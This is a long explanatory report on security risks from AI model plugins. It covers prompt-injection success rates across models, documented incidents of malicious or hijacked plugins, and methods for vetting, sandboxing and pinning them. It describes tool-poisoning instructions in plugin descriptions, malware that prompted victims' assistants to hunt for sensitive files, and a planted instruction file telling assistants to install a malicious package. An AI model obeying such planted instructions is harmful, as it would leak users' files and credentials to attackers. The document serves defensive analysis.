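Developers now train models to resist injected instructions, and some publish the results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. OpenAI added such results for GPT-5.6 in August 2026, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The version called Sol failed against about 0.05% of attacks delivered directly in chat. The figures relevant to plugins are those for instructions hidden in material such as emails, files or tool responses.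 Sol's average failure rate against these attacks was 3.77%, and two other versions, Terra and Luna, had rates of 3.32% and 2.94%.

Anthropic's models have improved a good deal between generations. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, Claude Sonnet's rate fell from 14.5% in version 4.5 to 1.9% in version 5. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software.

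Newer models are sometimes less safe. In the Dynatrace tests, Mistral Large 2 failed 21.6% of the time and its successor, Mistral Large 3, failed 43.7%. Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that more capable models were often easier to mislead, and suggested that this was because these models follow instructions better. The recent Claude results show that a developer can overcome this tendency. Shaikh and Montaruli think the gaps between models most likely come from differences in how much developers invest in training, though they didn't examine the training itself.

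It is less clear how far this resistance extends to unfamiliar attacks. The Dynatrace scenarios were based on published techniques, so some models may have been trained on similar ones. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), a study of tools that web pages offer to assistants, compared two older models with three newer ones. In three of the five conditions that relied on how the attacker described a tool, the newer models called the malicious tool 13 to 18 percentage points less often than the older ones. But in the two conditions that relied only on the tool being present, the newer models still called it 94% and 100% of the time.

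The attacks in these tests are much less reliable against the best models. But OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, so this improvement doesn't justify giving the assistant access to files on the assumption that the model will always resist.

### How to read a success rate

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, participants also had to keep any sign of the attack out of the assistant's final answer.

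The participants had some advantages over real attackers. They could see the conversation, knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and could revise their text after each failure. But they controlled only one piece of outside content, such as an email or a file, and had a single turn to succeed. An attacker who controls a plugin can also write its tool descriptions and may be able to try again in every conversation.

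Other tests of the same model can produce very different results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Opus 4.5's results on a Gray Swan benchmark of particularly strong attacks, and VentureBeat reports Anthropic's own figures for Opus 4.6. The table lists these alongside the competition result and two results for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacker's success rate |
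|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Public competition | Average per attempt | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Benchmark of strong attacks | 1, 10 and 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding environment, no extra safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 1 and 200 | 17.8% and 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Wang and colleagues | Average over test cases | 70.9% |
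| DeepSeek-R1 | Shaikh and Montaruli | Average over combinations | 3.6% |

The number of attempts explains much of the spread. If every attempt had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate per attempt would give the attacker a 38% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 99% chance in a hundred. The measured rates for Opus 4.5 were 33.6% and 63%, so the attempts were not independent. Presumably the attack succeeded early in some scenarios and kept failing in others, however often the attacker tried. Even so, the single-attempt figure badly understates the risk from a persistent attacker. A plugin's description enters the model's input in every conversation where the plugin is switched on, so whoever controls the plugin gets many attempts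 with no extra effort.

Test results also depend on whether the attacker can adapt. A fixed set of attack texts measures resistance to those texts, and a developer can train against them once they are public. A competition, or an automated attacker that revises its texts, is a harder test. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive automated attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards on. The system cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 may not use the same attacks, so the increase from zero for Opus 4.6 does not necessarily mean the newer model is less resistant.

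Opus 4.6 resisted attacks far less well on a graphical interface than in a constrained coding environment, so an attack success rate measured on one kind of client can't be applied to another. Safeguards outside the model also reduced the success rate on the graphical interface after 200 attempts, from 78.6% to 57.1%. The most relevant results for a company are therefore those from a client like its own, with the same safeguards switched on.

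The DeepSeek-R1 figures are hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues counted requested tool calls, while Shaikh and Montaruli counted only calls that the client sent or requests that reached their server. The two studies also used different attack texts. The Dynatrace researchers did not measure how often each model could complete its ordinary task without an attack. A model that uses tools poorly will look secure in such a test because the same weakness that makes it fail the user's task makes it fail the attacker's.

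Sample size matters most when a rate is close to zero. No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, but the true success rate could still be about 2%, even if the scenarios are representative.

Finally, a success rate doesn't measure how much an attacker gains from each success. If the invented company's assistant obeys a hostile plugin in 1% of conversations, those conversations expose 10 files when the assistant can reach only what the pipe check needs, and 8,000 when it has the engineer's full access. The harm implied by a success rate therefore depends on the permissions used in the test, and few companies will have the same ones.

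### The objection that the user installed the plugin

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of their findings to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's software kit said that protection should come from the client's review of tool calls. LangChain replied that its library is supposed to pass on plugins' text unchanged. Microsoft said of its AutoGen framework that the attacker "must already control the MCP server" and that AutoGen's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. The Haystack framework's maker, deepset, took a similar view but promised to explain the implications better in its documentation.

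Microsoft's answer is fair on one point, since these tests estimate the chance of a leak once a hostile plugin is connected, not how likely a company is to connect one. A company's overall risk depends on both. The answer is also persuasive for local plugins, which may be able to open files without the model's help. The Dynatrace researchers did run their malicious plugin locally, but they did so to make it run the same way every time, and a remote plugin's descriptions would reach the model in the same form.

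The objection is much weaker for a remote plugin. An engineer who installs the unit converter is trusting its vendor with numbers and units. To treat the converter as "trusted" in AutoGen's sense, the company would have to trust that vendor with everything the assistant can reach, including contracts the converter doesn't need. Hardly anybody who installs a unit converter means to give its vendor that much access.

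A takeover or an update can turn a vetted plugin hostile, so the objection is also wrong to assume that a plugin stays as it was when installed. Shaikh and Montaruli found that none of the frameworks compared a plugin's current description with its previous one, so clients built on them would not notice a changed description unless their developers had added a check. In both Rehberger's demonstration and the *Silent Egress* experiments, the attacker needed only a web page. Only actual incidents can show how often plugins turn hostile.

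## What attackers have done with malicious and hijacked plugins

In most publicly documented incidents, attackers could get data through the plugin's own code or a stored credential, so they did not try to manipulate the model. These incidents can't be used to estimate what share of plugins are malicious or hijacked, because nobody knows how many plugins are in use.

### An email plugin that copied every message

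In 2025 the security firm Koi found what it called the first malicious MCP plugin in real use, postmark-mcp. The plugin let an assistant send mail through Postmark, an email delivery service. Postmark had published its own plugin code on GitHub, and an outside developer copied it and released it under the same name on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled. A public malware record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), also dates the change to that version.

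The plugin already had the access it needed, because an email plugin has to handle the text of every email. Nobody instructed the model to do anything unusual. The model called the plugin with the right recipient and message, and the plugin's code then added the extra address. A user who carefully read each call in an approval window would have seen nothing wrong.

Koi's software flagged version 1.0.16 because it behaved differently from earlier versions. The developer didn't answer Koi's questions but did delete the package from npm. Copies that were already installed would keep forwarding mail until users removed them. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and encouraged affected users to check their email logs, according to The Stack.

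It is uncertain how much mail the developer received. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day from about 300 organisations, assuming that a fifth of the plugin's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. Koi presents this as a guess, and it sells the product that detected the plugin. Download counts are also a poor measure of users, because one person or an automated system may download a package many times.

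A list of permitted web destinations stopped every leak in the *Silent Egress* experiments, but it would probably not have stopped this one, because the copies left as ordinary email through the service the plugin was supposed to use. Catching them would have required checking each message's recipients after the plugin had finished with it.

### A modified extension in Cursor's marketplace

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding assistant, and an official extension runs it inside a code editor. The extension is closer to a client than to a plugin, but people install and update it the same way. On 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace served a malicious version that Anthropic had not written. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) traces this to a compromise of the marketplace itself. Cursor said that at most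 5,000 users had installed the malicious version, over about eleven hours. Some of them may have received it through an automatic update.

The added code ran when the editor started, with the user's permissions and without involving the model. It sent the attackers a message with details of the machine, including the username, the network address and the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like credentials. It also tried to let the attackers log in remotely, which would have exposed the user's files. According to Cursor's analysis, this step needed administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most Macs and Windows machines. Researchers saw no further malware arrive. The confirmed loss is therefore small, although the attackers had prepared for a much larger one.

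The research group OpenSourceMalware disclosed the problem. Cursor briefly took the marketplace down to remove the extension, and Anthropic published a new version through two other marketplaces. Cursor told affected users to clean their machines even if the remote login had failed, because the code left other changes behind.

A similar attack in May 2026 lasted only 11 minutes. Attackers published a malicious version of Nx Console, an editor extension with more than 2.2 million installations. According to VentureBeat, it collected access tokens for GitHub, Amazon's cloud and other services, and looked specifically for Claude Code's settings file. A day later, GitHub confirmed that a different poisoned extension had led to the theft of about 3,800 repositories. Neither extension was an assistant's plugin, but both ran on the kind of machine where developers keep assistants and their credentials.

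### Fake plugins on GitHub

On 26 November 2026 the security firm Apiiro reported two fake plugins on GitHub that were malicious from the start. They were made for users of the crypto exchanges Lighter and Aster and offered to check a trader's volume and reward points. A user had to download one and connect it to an assistant such as Claude or Cursor, which then started it with the user's permissions. In Apiiro's test, the malware was running before the assistant made its first tool call, according to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026). Apiiro found no planted instruction for the model and no flaw in the assistants.

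One piece of malware took browser data, crypto wallets, password databases and data from chat programs. Another replaced crypto addresses that the user copied with the attackers' addresses. Those addresses had received about $49,900 since February, which may differ from what victims lost. That total covers the whole operation. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) puts the operation at 36 live repositories when Apiiro reported it, only two of which were plugins. Nobody has published a count of victims.

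The attackers also made the repositories look popular. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or commented on the ones Apiiro measured, 1,222 appeared to belong to a batch of fake accounts. One of the operation's repositories came first in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might run. GitHub had removed 17 of the 36 repositories by 26 November, but the attackers were still adding new ones two days later. Scanners that watch package registries could not have caught these plugins because they were never in a registry.

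Other attackers have imitated genuine plugins. In a case that Straiker investigated, attackers copied a plugin for the Oura health-tracking ring, added malware and submitted the copy to public plugin directories. OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026) records an npm package from June 2026 that imitated the name of the official GitHub plugin and sent out details of the machine as soon as anyone installed it. In September 2026, attackers compromised packages of a legitimate product, MemOS, which gives assistants a long-term memory. Zanki (2026), in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, found that the compromised packages, one of which was a plugin, installed programs that stole developers' secrets.

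Kaspersky staged one much-discussed plugin attack in its own laboratory and described it on its research site, Securelist. Its team wrote a plugin that offered help with software projects while searching the machine for keys, passwords and wallet files. The security alert and investigation in the report were also staged. The test confirms that an unconfined local plugin can read the user's files, but it does not show how often attackers do this. As in most of the real attacks, the team did not need to persuade the model, because the plugin's own code searched for the data and sent it out.

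### Attempts to use the victim's own assistant

The real attack that most resembles laboratory tests of tool poisoning came in February 2026, when attackers published a set of npm packages, several with names close to those of popular ones. The packages stole credentials with their own code and also connected a malicious plugin to any coding assistant they found on the machine. The plugin's tool descriptions contained instructions for the model to collect keys and hand them over.

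In *SANDWORM_MODE*, an analysis for the security firm Endor Labs, Raj (2026) found that the plugin saved what it received to a file on the victim's own machine, but found no code that sent the file anywhere. The attackers may not have finished this part, or they may have planned to collect the file later. The case confirms that attackers have tried tool poisoning outside a laboratory, but not that they stole data this way. The known packages are no longer on npm.

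In one confirmed theft, attackers used victims' AI models, though not through a plugin. In August 2025, attackers obtained a credential for publishing Nx, a set of tools for building software, and released malicious versions. The malware took tokens directly and published them in public repositories, exposing more than 1,700 users. It also started any AI assistant it found and sent it a prompt, as if from the user, to look for sensitive files. The malware itself then sent the files out.

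The assistants were unreliable tools for stealing data. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that about half the victims had an assistant installed, and that Claude refused in almost a quarter of its interactions. Other attempts failed because the assistant's configuration was incomplete or because the assistant searched only the Nx folder, which held nothing sensitive. Using the assistants yielded data in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files obtained this way, compared with more than 2,000 secrets in the attack as a whole.

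In late 2026, attackers were still trying to manipulate models with written instructions. On 22 October, the security firm Forever Security reported finding a planted instruction file in a customer's downloads folder. Coding assistants treat files of that type as standing instructions, and this one contained an instruction to install a malicious package. The firm says it stopped the assistant before any code ran but couldn't determine how the file got there (Marc David, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, 2026). In the firm's tests, similar files took control of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

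### How often attackers needed the model

The table covers the cases with enough published detail to classify, including the two that did not involve a plugin. It is not a complete record of such attacks.

| Case | How the attacker got in | Instructions to the model | What the attacker took or tried to take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx build tools, August 2025 | Stolen publishing credential | Yes, to find files | Over 2,000 secrets, fewer than 100 of them found through the model |
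| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Update to a copied plugin | None | Every email sent through the plugin |
| SANDWORM_MODE, February 2026 | Malicious packages that added a plugin | Yes, in tool descriptions | Credentials; no confirmed loss through the model |
| Copied Oura plugin, February 2026 | Malicious from the start | None reported | Data on the user's machine |
| Imitation GitHub plugin, June 2026 | Malicious from the start | None reported | Details of the machine |
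| MemOS memory plugin, September 2026 | Hijacked packages | None reported | Developers' secrets |
| Planted instruction file, October 2026 | Unknown | Yes, in the file | Nothing; stopped in time |
| Claude Code extension, October 2026 | Compromised marketplace | None reported | Details of the machine; attempted remote access |
| Lighter and Aster plugins, November 2026 | Malicious from the start | None | Browser data, passwords and crypto wallets |

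Attackers instructed a model in three of the nine cases. Only one of those, the Nx attack, is known to have taken data with the model's help, and the malware's direct methods produced at least 20 times as many secrets as the model did. Seven of the nine cases involved a plugin or an assistant's extension. One of those seven included instructions for the model, and nobody has shown that the instructions led to a leak.

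Attackers who have stored credentials can do damage without a plugin. In the second phase of the Nx attack, the attackers used stolen tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes how attackers used a single unrevoked key to LiteLLM, software that passes requests to AI models, to steal GitHub tokens and then publish a malicious package. A flawed plugin can also leak its users' credentials, even if it isn't malicious. At the German web host Mittwald, an attacker read session tokens through such a plugin and compromised 56 customer projects, according to Marc David's *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (2026).

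Studies of malicious "skills" provide a larger sample. A skill is a set of instructions, often with scripts, that an assistant loads for a particular kind of task. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) classified 157 malicious skills. The attack relied on code in 110 of them (70%), even though a skill's text is there to instruct the model. It relied on manipulating the model's instructions in 16 (10%) and did both in 8 (5%). The skills that only manipulated instructions were much less likely to send data out.

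Two other studies had similar findings. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from public repositories and found only 12 (1.7%) that targeted the assistant's goals, instructions or role. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), 35 of 82 disguised malicious skills stole credentials and another 34 installed malware.

These percentages are less reliable than the sample sizes suggest, because a few large campaigns produced most of the 703 skills and a single source produced 85 of the 157. If one of those attackers had preferred persuasion, the totals would look very different. The code and persuasion categories also overlap, because a skill's text may tell the assistant to run the malicious script. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a campaign called ClawHavoc, which took passwords, private keys and wallet data, as an example of skills that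 direct the assistant to read and send credentials. The model may therefore have contributed to some thefts that other researchers would attribute to code.

### Approving tool calls protects against only one route

Asking the user to approve each tool call can stop a model that has been persuaded to misuse a tool, but it has no effect on code that runs at other times. The imitation GitHub plugin sent its data during installation, the fake crypto plugins started their malware at launch, and the modified Claude Code extension acted when the editor opened. With postmark-mcp, the user would have seen a call, but the call itself was legitimate.

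The first question about a plugin that runs on the user's machine is therefore what its process can read and where it can connect. Securelist recommends running plugins in containers or virtual machines that contain only the folders they need. A local version of the unit converter, for example, could still convert inches to millimetres in a container with no files and no network connection.

Confinement protects data much less when the plugin needs that data to work. The company's mail plugin has to receive every email the engineer sends, including attachments, and it has to reach a mail server. If its next version behaved like postmark-mcp, the plugin would obtain the specification the first time the engineer emailed it to a colleague, without needing any of the other 8,000 files or any help from the model. Here the company depends mainly on vetting the plugin's code, controlling its updates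 and checking where mail actually goes.

The assistant can also mislead its user before there is any tool call to approve. The security company Island investigated a campaign of about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, some of which posed as skills and plugins. In its tests, Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all brought up repositories from the campaign without being given a link. An engineer who asks an assistant to recommend a converter could therefore install malware on its advice.

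Resistance to prompt injection is still just as important for the remote converter, whose owner can reach a contract only through the model. Most of the public cases come from developers' machines, where a plugin could take files directly. If a company confines its plugins and narrows their credentials, direct theft becomes harder, and an attacker who still wants the files has more reason to try prompt injection. The public cases are therefore a better guide to attacks on unprotected machines than to attacks on a well-secured assistant.

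### Why persuasion may be under-reported

The firms that found these attacks mostly look for malicious code. Koi compares versions of packages, Endor Labs scans packages soon after publication, and Apiiro examined repositories. The vendor of a remote plugin can change the plugin's description or replies without publishing anything these methods would examine. If the unit converter's vendor began sending hostile text to selected customers, these firms might all miss it.

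Victims may not find out about an attack. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites a demonstration by the security firm Mitiga in which a skill extracted a complete codebase in four user interactions and left the audit log empty. The data left through the assistant's normal network channels. Even a log of every file the assistant opens may not show why it opened them, unless the log also keeps the text the model had read. Without that text, an investigator could mistake a successful injection for an employee's carelessness or a model error.

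*Denying the Worm* (2026), by the security company CrowdStrike, measured how hard such activity is to spot by studying 14 behaviours of the SANDWORM_MODE malware. Nine produced a usable signal, but only two were distinctive enough to justify alerting customers, because coding assistants and automated build systems legitimately do many of the same things. The malware also waited two to four days on developers' machines, so records of the installation might no longer exist when the worst behaviour began. Most of these behaviours came from ordinary code, which means direct theft is hard to spot too, so these results alone don't show that persuasion is more under-reported than direct theft.

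Vendors' decisions probably hide some cases too. The organisations that rejected Shaikh and Montaruli's reports regarded hostile plugin text as the user's responsibility, and a vendor that takes this view has little reason to publish a security notice. Other vendors may strengthen their models or clients without saying that an attack prompted the change, so there is no public count of such fixes.

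Still, attackers have a practical reason to prefer code. Malware on an unprotected machine does the same thing every time, whereas in the Nx attack the assistant had to be installed and configured, follow the instructions, and search the right place. When a plugin runs on the user's machine, attackers therefore probably persuade the assistant less often than they use code, even allowing for missed cases. Remote plugins with no access of their own to the user's files don't give attackers that easier method, and few people are in a position to notice a theft, so the absence of confirmed thefts is much weaker evidence that persuasion is rare there.

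## Deciding which plugins to admit, and checking them when they change

The postmark-mcp plugin worked properly for 15 versions before its developer added a line of code that copied users' mail. A company that carefully reviewed one of those versions would probably have approved it. A company therefore has to review each plugin before admitting it and notice when it changes afterwards.

### Whether to have the plugin, and whose it is

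The review starts by deciding whether the company needs the plugin. The invented company's unit converter multiplies inches by 25.4. The company's programmers could write that function in a few minutes, and then no outside vendor's text would reach the model. The mail plugin is harder to replace, but an assistant that only checks pipe diameters may not need to send mail. A company can sometimes admit only part of a plugin because, according to PromptArmor, which sells plugin monitoring, Claude has separate permission settings for individual tools.

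The reviewer then identifies the publisher. A familiar name doesn't prove who published a plugin, as the postmark-mcp case showed. The safest way to find the real plugin is to follow a link from the service's own website.

The MCP Registry, the protocol's official catalogue of public plugins, ties each plugin's name to a GitHub account or web domain that the publisher has proved it controls. This stops a stranger from publishing under Postmark's domain, but the stranger could still register a similar one, and a publisher who passes the check may still be dishonest.

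With a hosted plugin, the reviewer should also ask who else receives the data. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reports that 189 of the 487 plugins in Claude's directory appear to use a second AI service to answer requests. A company that has assessed Anthropic and the plugin's vendor may never have heard of the firm that runs that service.

### What marketplace operators check

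A company can choose plugins from a public marketplace or keep its own registry of approved ones. A marketplace saves work, but its operator may check less than users assume.

OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* make publishers prove their identity, as individuals or businesses, and supply a working demo account. OpenAI imports the plugin's tool definitions and "may perform automated scans or manual reviews". It often rejects plugins because, for example, a tool labeled read-only changes data, or the plugin returns personal data that its privacy policy doesn't mention.

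Anthropic scans every submission automatically and lists it as "Community" by default. If it considers a plugin highly useful, it may then select it for "Verified" status, for which reviewers test each tool. Anthropic rejects descriptions that contain hidden instructions, interfere with other tools or tell Claude to call software the user didn't ask for. Those rules would exclude the poisoned descriptions in Invariant Labs' tests, if the reviewers spotted them. But Anthropic says verification "isn't a security audit". It also doesn't require proof that the publisher owns the plugin's domain.

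The official MCP Registry does much less. It describes its moderation as "quite permissive" and leaves code scanning to package registries such as npm and to the marketplaces that reuse its data. According to the security firm Socket, Antanavicius, a maintainer, said in 2025 that the project was deferring countermeasures against tool poisoning until after its first version.

| Operator | Before listing | After a change |
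|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Checks the publisher's identity, imports tool definitions, may scan or review manually | Runs automated checks on new and changed definitions |
| Anthropic, Community | Scans automatically for compliance with its policy | Lets developers change tools without resubmitting |
| Anthropic, Verified | Also tests each tool | Lets developers change tools without resubmitting |
| MCP Registry | Checks that the publisher controls the account or domain | Removes illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken plugins |

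Anthropic's commitment to checking plugins again after admitting them is somewhat unclear. Its directory policy promises "initial and ongoing reviews", but a July 2026 version of its *Manage your listing after publishing* told developers there was "no scheduled re-review". Both can be true if Anthropic reviews plugins again at irregular times or after complaints. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives an error rate for its automated scans in these documents, so a company can't work out how many poisoned descriptions the scans miss.

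A company's own registry takes more effort but lets the company decide what its staff may use and when they get an update. JFrog describes a registry product that scans each public plugin for known vulnerabilities and licence problems before a project may use it. A company with three plugins could keep a list instead. A sensible compromise is to find candidates in a marketplace and let staff connect only those on the company's list. Claude's business plans support this by requiring an administrator to add a plugin before ordinary members can connect to it.

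### Reading the tool text and the permissions

The reviewer should read everything the plugin gives the model, and should get it from the plugin itself rather than its marketplace listing. This includes each tool's name, description, arguments and labels, as well as any general instructions for the model. ChatGPT began accepting such instructions from plugins in 2026, and 283 plugins were using them by the end of June.

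An instruction written without malice can also cause a leak. The Aleph plugin's instructions had the model submit feedback whenever one of the plugin's tools gave a wrong or incomplete result. PromptArmor pointed out that this feedback could contain sensitive data the user was working on. A reviewer who looked only for signs of malice might have approved the plugin.

The unit converter's description should cover a number, a unit and a result. Any mention of files, other plugins or the rest of the conversation is a reason to reject the plugin. A free-text argument with no clear purpose is also a reason, because the model could use it to send the plugin a contract.

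A person can read a few tool descriptions in minutes and judge whether each instruction fits the tool. This becomes impractical for large plugins such as Zscaler's, which gained 122 tools in one day of PromptArmor's study. An automatic scanner can read all the descriptions, look for hidden characters and pick out the ones a person should read first. It is less reliable at deciding whether an ordinary-looking instruction belongs in a description, so a person should still read the descriptions of any plugin that will run beside confidential files, even if the scan finds nothing.

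The reviewer then lists the permissions the plugin requests and matches each one to a tool that needs it. The converter needs no permissions. The reviewer also checks which tools are labelled read-only, because Claude can run those without asking the user to confirm each call. Anthropic requires developers to put reading and writing in separate tools, which makes it easier to admit one without the other. Finally, the reviewer checks the plugin's login method, because Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older plugins may not have kept up.

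### Running the plugin in isolation

A reviewer can test a local plugin in a container with fake files and fake credentials, and watch where it tries to connect. A hosted plugin runs on its vendor's machines, so the reviewer can only connect it to a test account and examine its replies. This is a reason to run the converter locally, in a container without a network connection. The reason is weaker for a mail plugin hosted by the company's existing mail provider, because that provider already holds the mail.

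Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026) automated part of this test in *MCP-SandboxScan*. Their tool, SandScope, puts unique marker strings in the plugin's settings, in a folder of test files and in the arguments of tool calls. It starts the plugin, requests its tool list, calls tools that look harmless and searches the replies for the markers. If a marker from a file appears in a reply, the plugin has read the file and passed some of it to the model. SandScope also recognises markers in a few simple encodings and separately records apparent attempts to use the network.

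The researchers first tried SandScope on 30 programs whose behaviour they knew. It flagged 16 of the 18 that should have triggered a finding and none of the 12 clean ones. Both misses were programs imitating malware that contacts its operator, behaviour a company would badly want to catch. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but with only 12 clean programs, the true rate could still be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence.

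Real plugins were harder to test. The researchers collected 100 popular repositories and prepared 91 for testing, but SandScope completed a basic scan of only 35. Most of the others failed to build or start. SandScope did better on repositories dedicated to a single plugin, scanning 28 of 42. A company should therefore expect to set up many plugins by hand before it can test them.

In a deeper test of 33 plugins, 12 included markers in their replies. Tan and colleagues don't treat these as confirmed vulnerabilities. One plugin returned a value from its private settings, which could expose a real credential. Another only repeated an invalid argument in an error message.

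The same test roughly shows what a reviewer would miss by reading descriptions alone. Nine of the 33 plugins showed signs of network use, but for four of them SandScope had found nothing in the tool information to suggest it. Some of those four cases may be mistakes by SandScope's classifier rather than misleading descriptions. Running a plugin can miss things too, since 14 plugins declared functions that could use the network but showed no sign of doing so during the test.

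A clean result from SandScope is weak evidence that a plugin is safe. SandScope skips tools whose names suggest that they write, delete or run things, so it would miss malicious behaviour in them. It can't recognise data that a plugin has encrypted or summarised. A plugin that waits a few days before doing anything malicious, as the SANDWORM_MODE malware did, could also pass. SandScope runs many plugins without containing them, and the researchers advise putting those in a separate sandbox.

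### Recording the approved version and pinning it

If the plugin passes, the company records its source, version, tool text and permissions, along with who approved it and why. It also names an owner, who handles alerts about the plugin, decides whether to accept changes and removes it when nobody needs it any more. Without an owner, an alert about a change may not reach anyone who knows what the plugin is for.

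The company can then pin the plugin, meaning that it allows only the approved version to run. The usual method is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file or text. Changing even one letter produces a different fingerprint, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one. Writing H for the hash function, the software blocks the plugin if

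H(current code) ≠ H(approved code) or H(current tool text) ≠ H(approved tool text).

Invariant Labs recommended in 2025 that clients use a hash to check whether a plugin has changed. The hash has to cover everything the model reads, including arguments, labels and general instructions. For a local plugin, it also has to cover the other packages the plugin loads. The software should sort the tools into a fixed order before hashing them, or a harmless reordering will block the plugin. A hash shows only that something has changed, so the company using the assistant should also keep the approved code and text for comparison.

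| Event | Local plugin run from a stored copy | Hosted plugin |
|---|---|---|
| The developer rewrites a description or adds a tool | Blocked | Blocked |
| The developer changes the code but not the tool text | Blocked | Missed |
| A tool's reply contains hostile text | Missed | Missed |
| The plugin was already malicious when the company approved it | Missed | Missed |

Pinning would have kept version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp from automatically replacing an approved version. Somebody would still have had to find the added line, but one new line is much easier to spot when comparing two versions than when reading the whole program for the first time. Docker, which makes software for running programs in containers, pins each plugin in its catalogue to a particular version of the source code. It checks for newer versions every night and, when it finds one, opens a change request that people can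 inspect.

A hosted plugin's vendor can change the code at any time, and the company has no copy to hash. OpenAI, which has the same problem, compares each plugin's current tool definitions with the published ones and keeps using a changed tool's old definition until the new one passes automated checks. But it stores only the definitions, so it warns developers that "server changes take effect before a scan can discover or approve them".

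OpenAI used to lock a plugin's tool names and descriptions until the developer resubmitted the plugin, according to an earlier rule quoted in a forum post, *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*. New definitions now go live automatically once they pass OpenAI's checks, so they can change without the customer's approval. In Claude, new tools become available on the next connection. A company that wants to pin hosted plugins may therefore need its own software between the client and the plugin.

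Anthropic has more control when developers distribute files instead of running a server. It scans each new version of the files and keeps offering the previous version until the new one is ready to publish.

### How often plugins change

PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* found that 931 of 2,517 plugins (37%) changed in some way from mid-May to the end of June 2026. A change could be as minor as a reworded description. In July, Antipov (2026) covered the study in a Russian news report, *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?*, but made the narrower claim that a third of Claude and ChatGPT plugins had changed their permissions within six weeks.

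| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| New tools in existing plugins | 1,686 |
| Rewritten tool descriptions | 1,127 |
| Tools that changed what input they accept | 664 |
| New permission scopes requested | 86 |
| Plugins that changed the address they communicate through | 50 |
| Read-only plugins that gained tools for changing data | 21 |

Far fewer than a third of the plugins requested new permissions. Slack went from 1 scope to 34, Brex added 16 and Dropbox added 8. If those 57 new scopes are among the 86 in the table, the other 29 came from at most 29 plugins, so at most 32 plugins, or about 1.3%, requested new scopes. A plugin can also become more powerful without a new scope by adding tools that use its existing access, which is one reason to pin the tool list as well as the permissions.

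The 37% figure also probably understates the share of established plugins that changed. PromptArmor describes the 2,517 plugins as already live, but its own charts show 1,442 at the start and 2,468 at the end, so the total probably includes plugins that were added partway through and had less time to change. PromptArmor sells a service that tracks these changes, and it doesn't claim that any of them were malicious.

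Even so, the study suggests how much work pinning would involve. At this rate, a company with 30 plugins would see about 11 of them change in six weeks, or nearly two a week. Some would change repeatedly, since PromptArmor counted 310 changes for Datadog. If every change blocks a plugin that staff rely on, the owner will be under pressure to approve updates without reading them.

The most effective way for the owner to reduce the work is to admit fewer plugins, but matching the depth of each review to the change also helps. A reworded description takes only a minute to read, and somebody should read it, because a malicious change might look like a routine one. If a plugin adds a scope or a tool that can send data, the company should decide again whether it wants the plugin. Dropbox's plugin went from 8 tools to 24 during the study, and the number that could change data rose from 3 to 10.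 A company that had approved it for finding files would need to review it almost as if it were new.

### Plugins that nobody maintains

A plugin can also become dangerous because it doesn't change. If its developers have stopped fixing it, a pin will preserve its flaws indefinitely.

*AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which the security group Glow Labs examined real sessions with coding assistants. When a developer asked for a GitHub plugin, for example, the assistant chose an old Anthropic sample instead of the plugin that GitHub maintains. According to its repository, the sample will receive no more security updates. In 98% of the sessions, the assistant appears to have taken the old name from its model's training data, and in the rest the user had asked for the old package.

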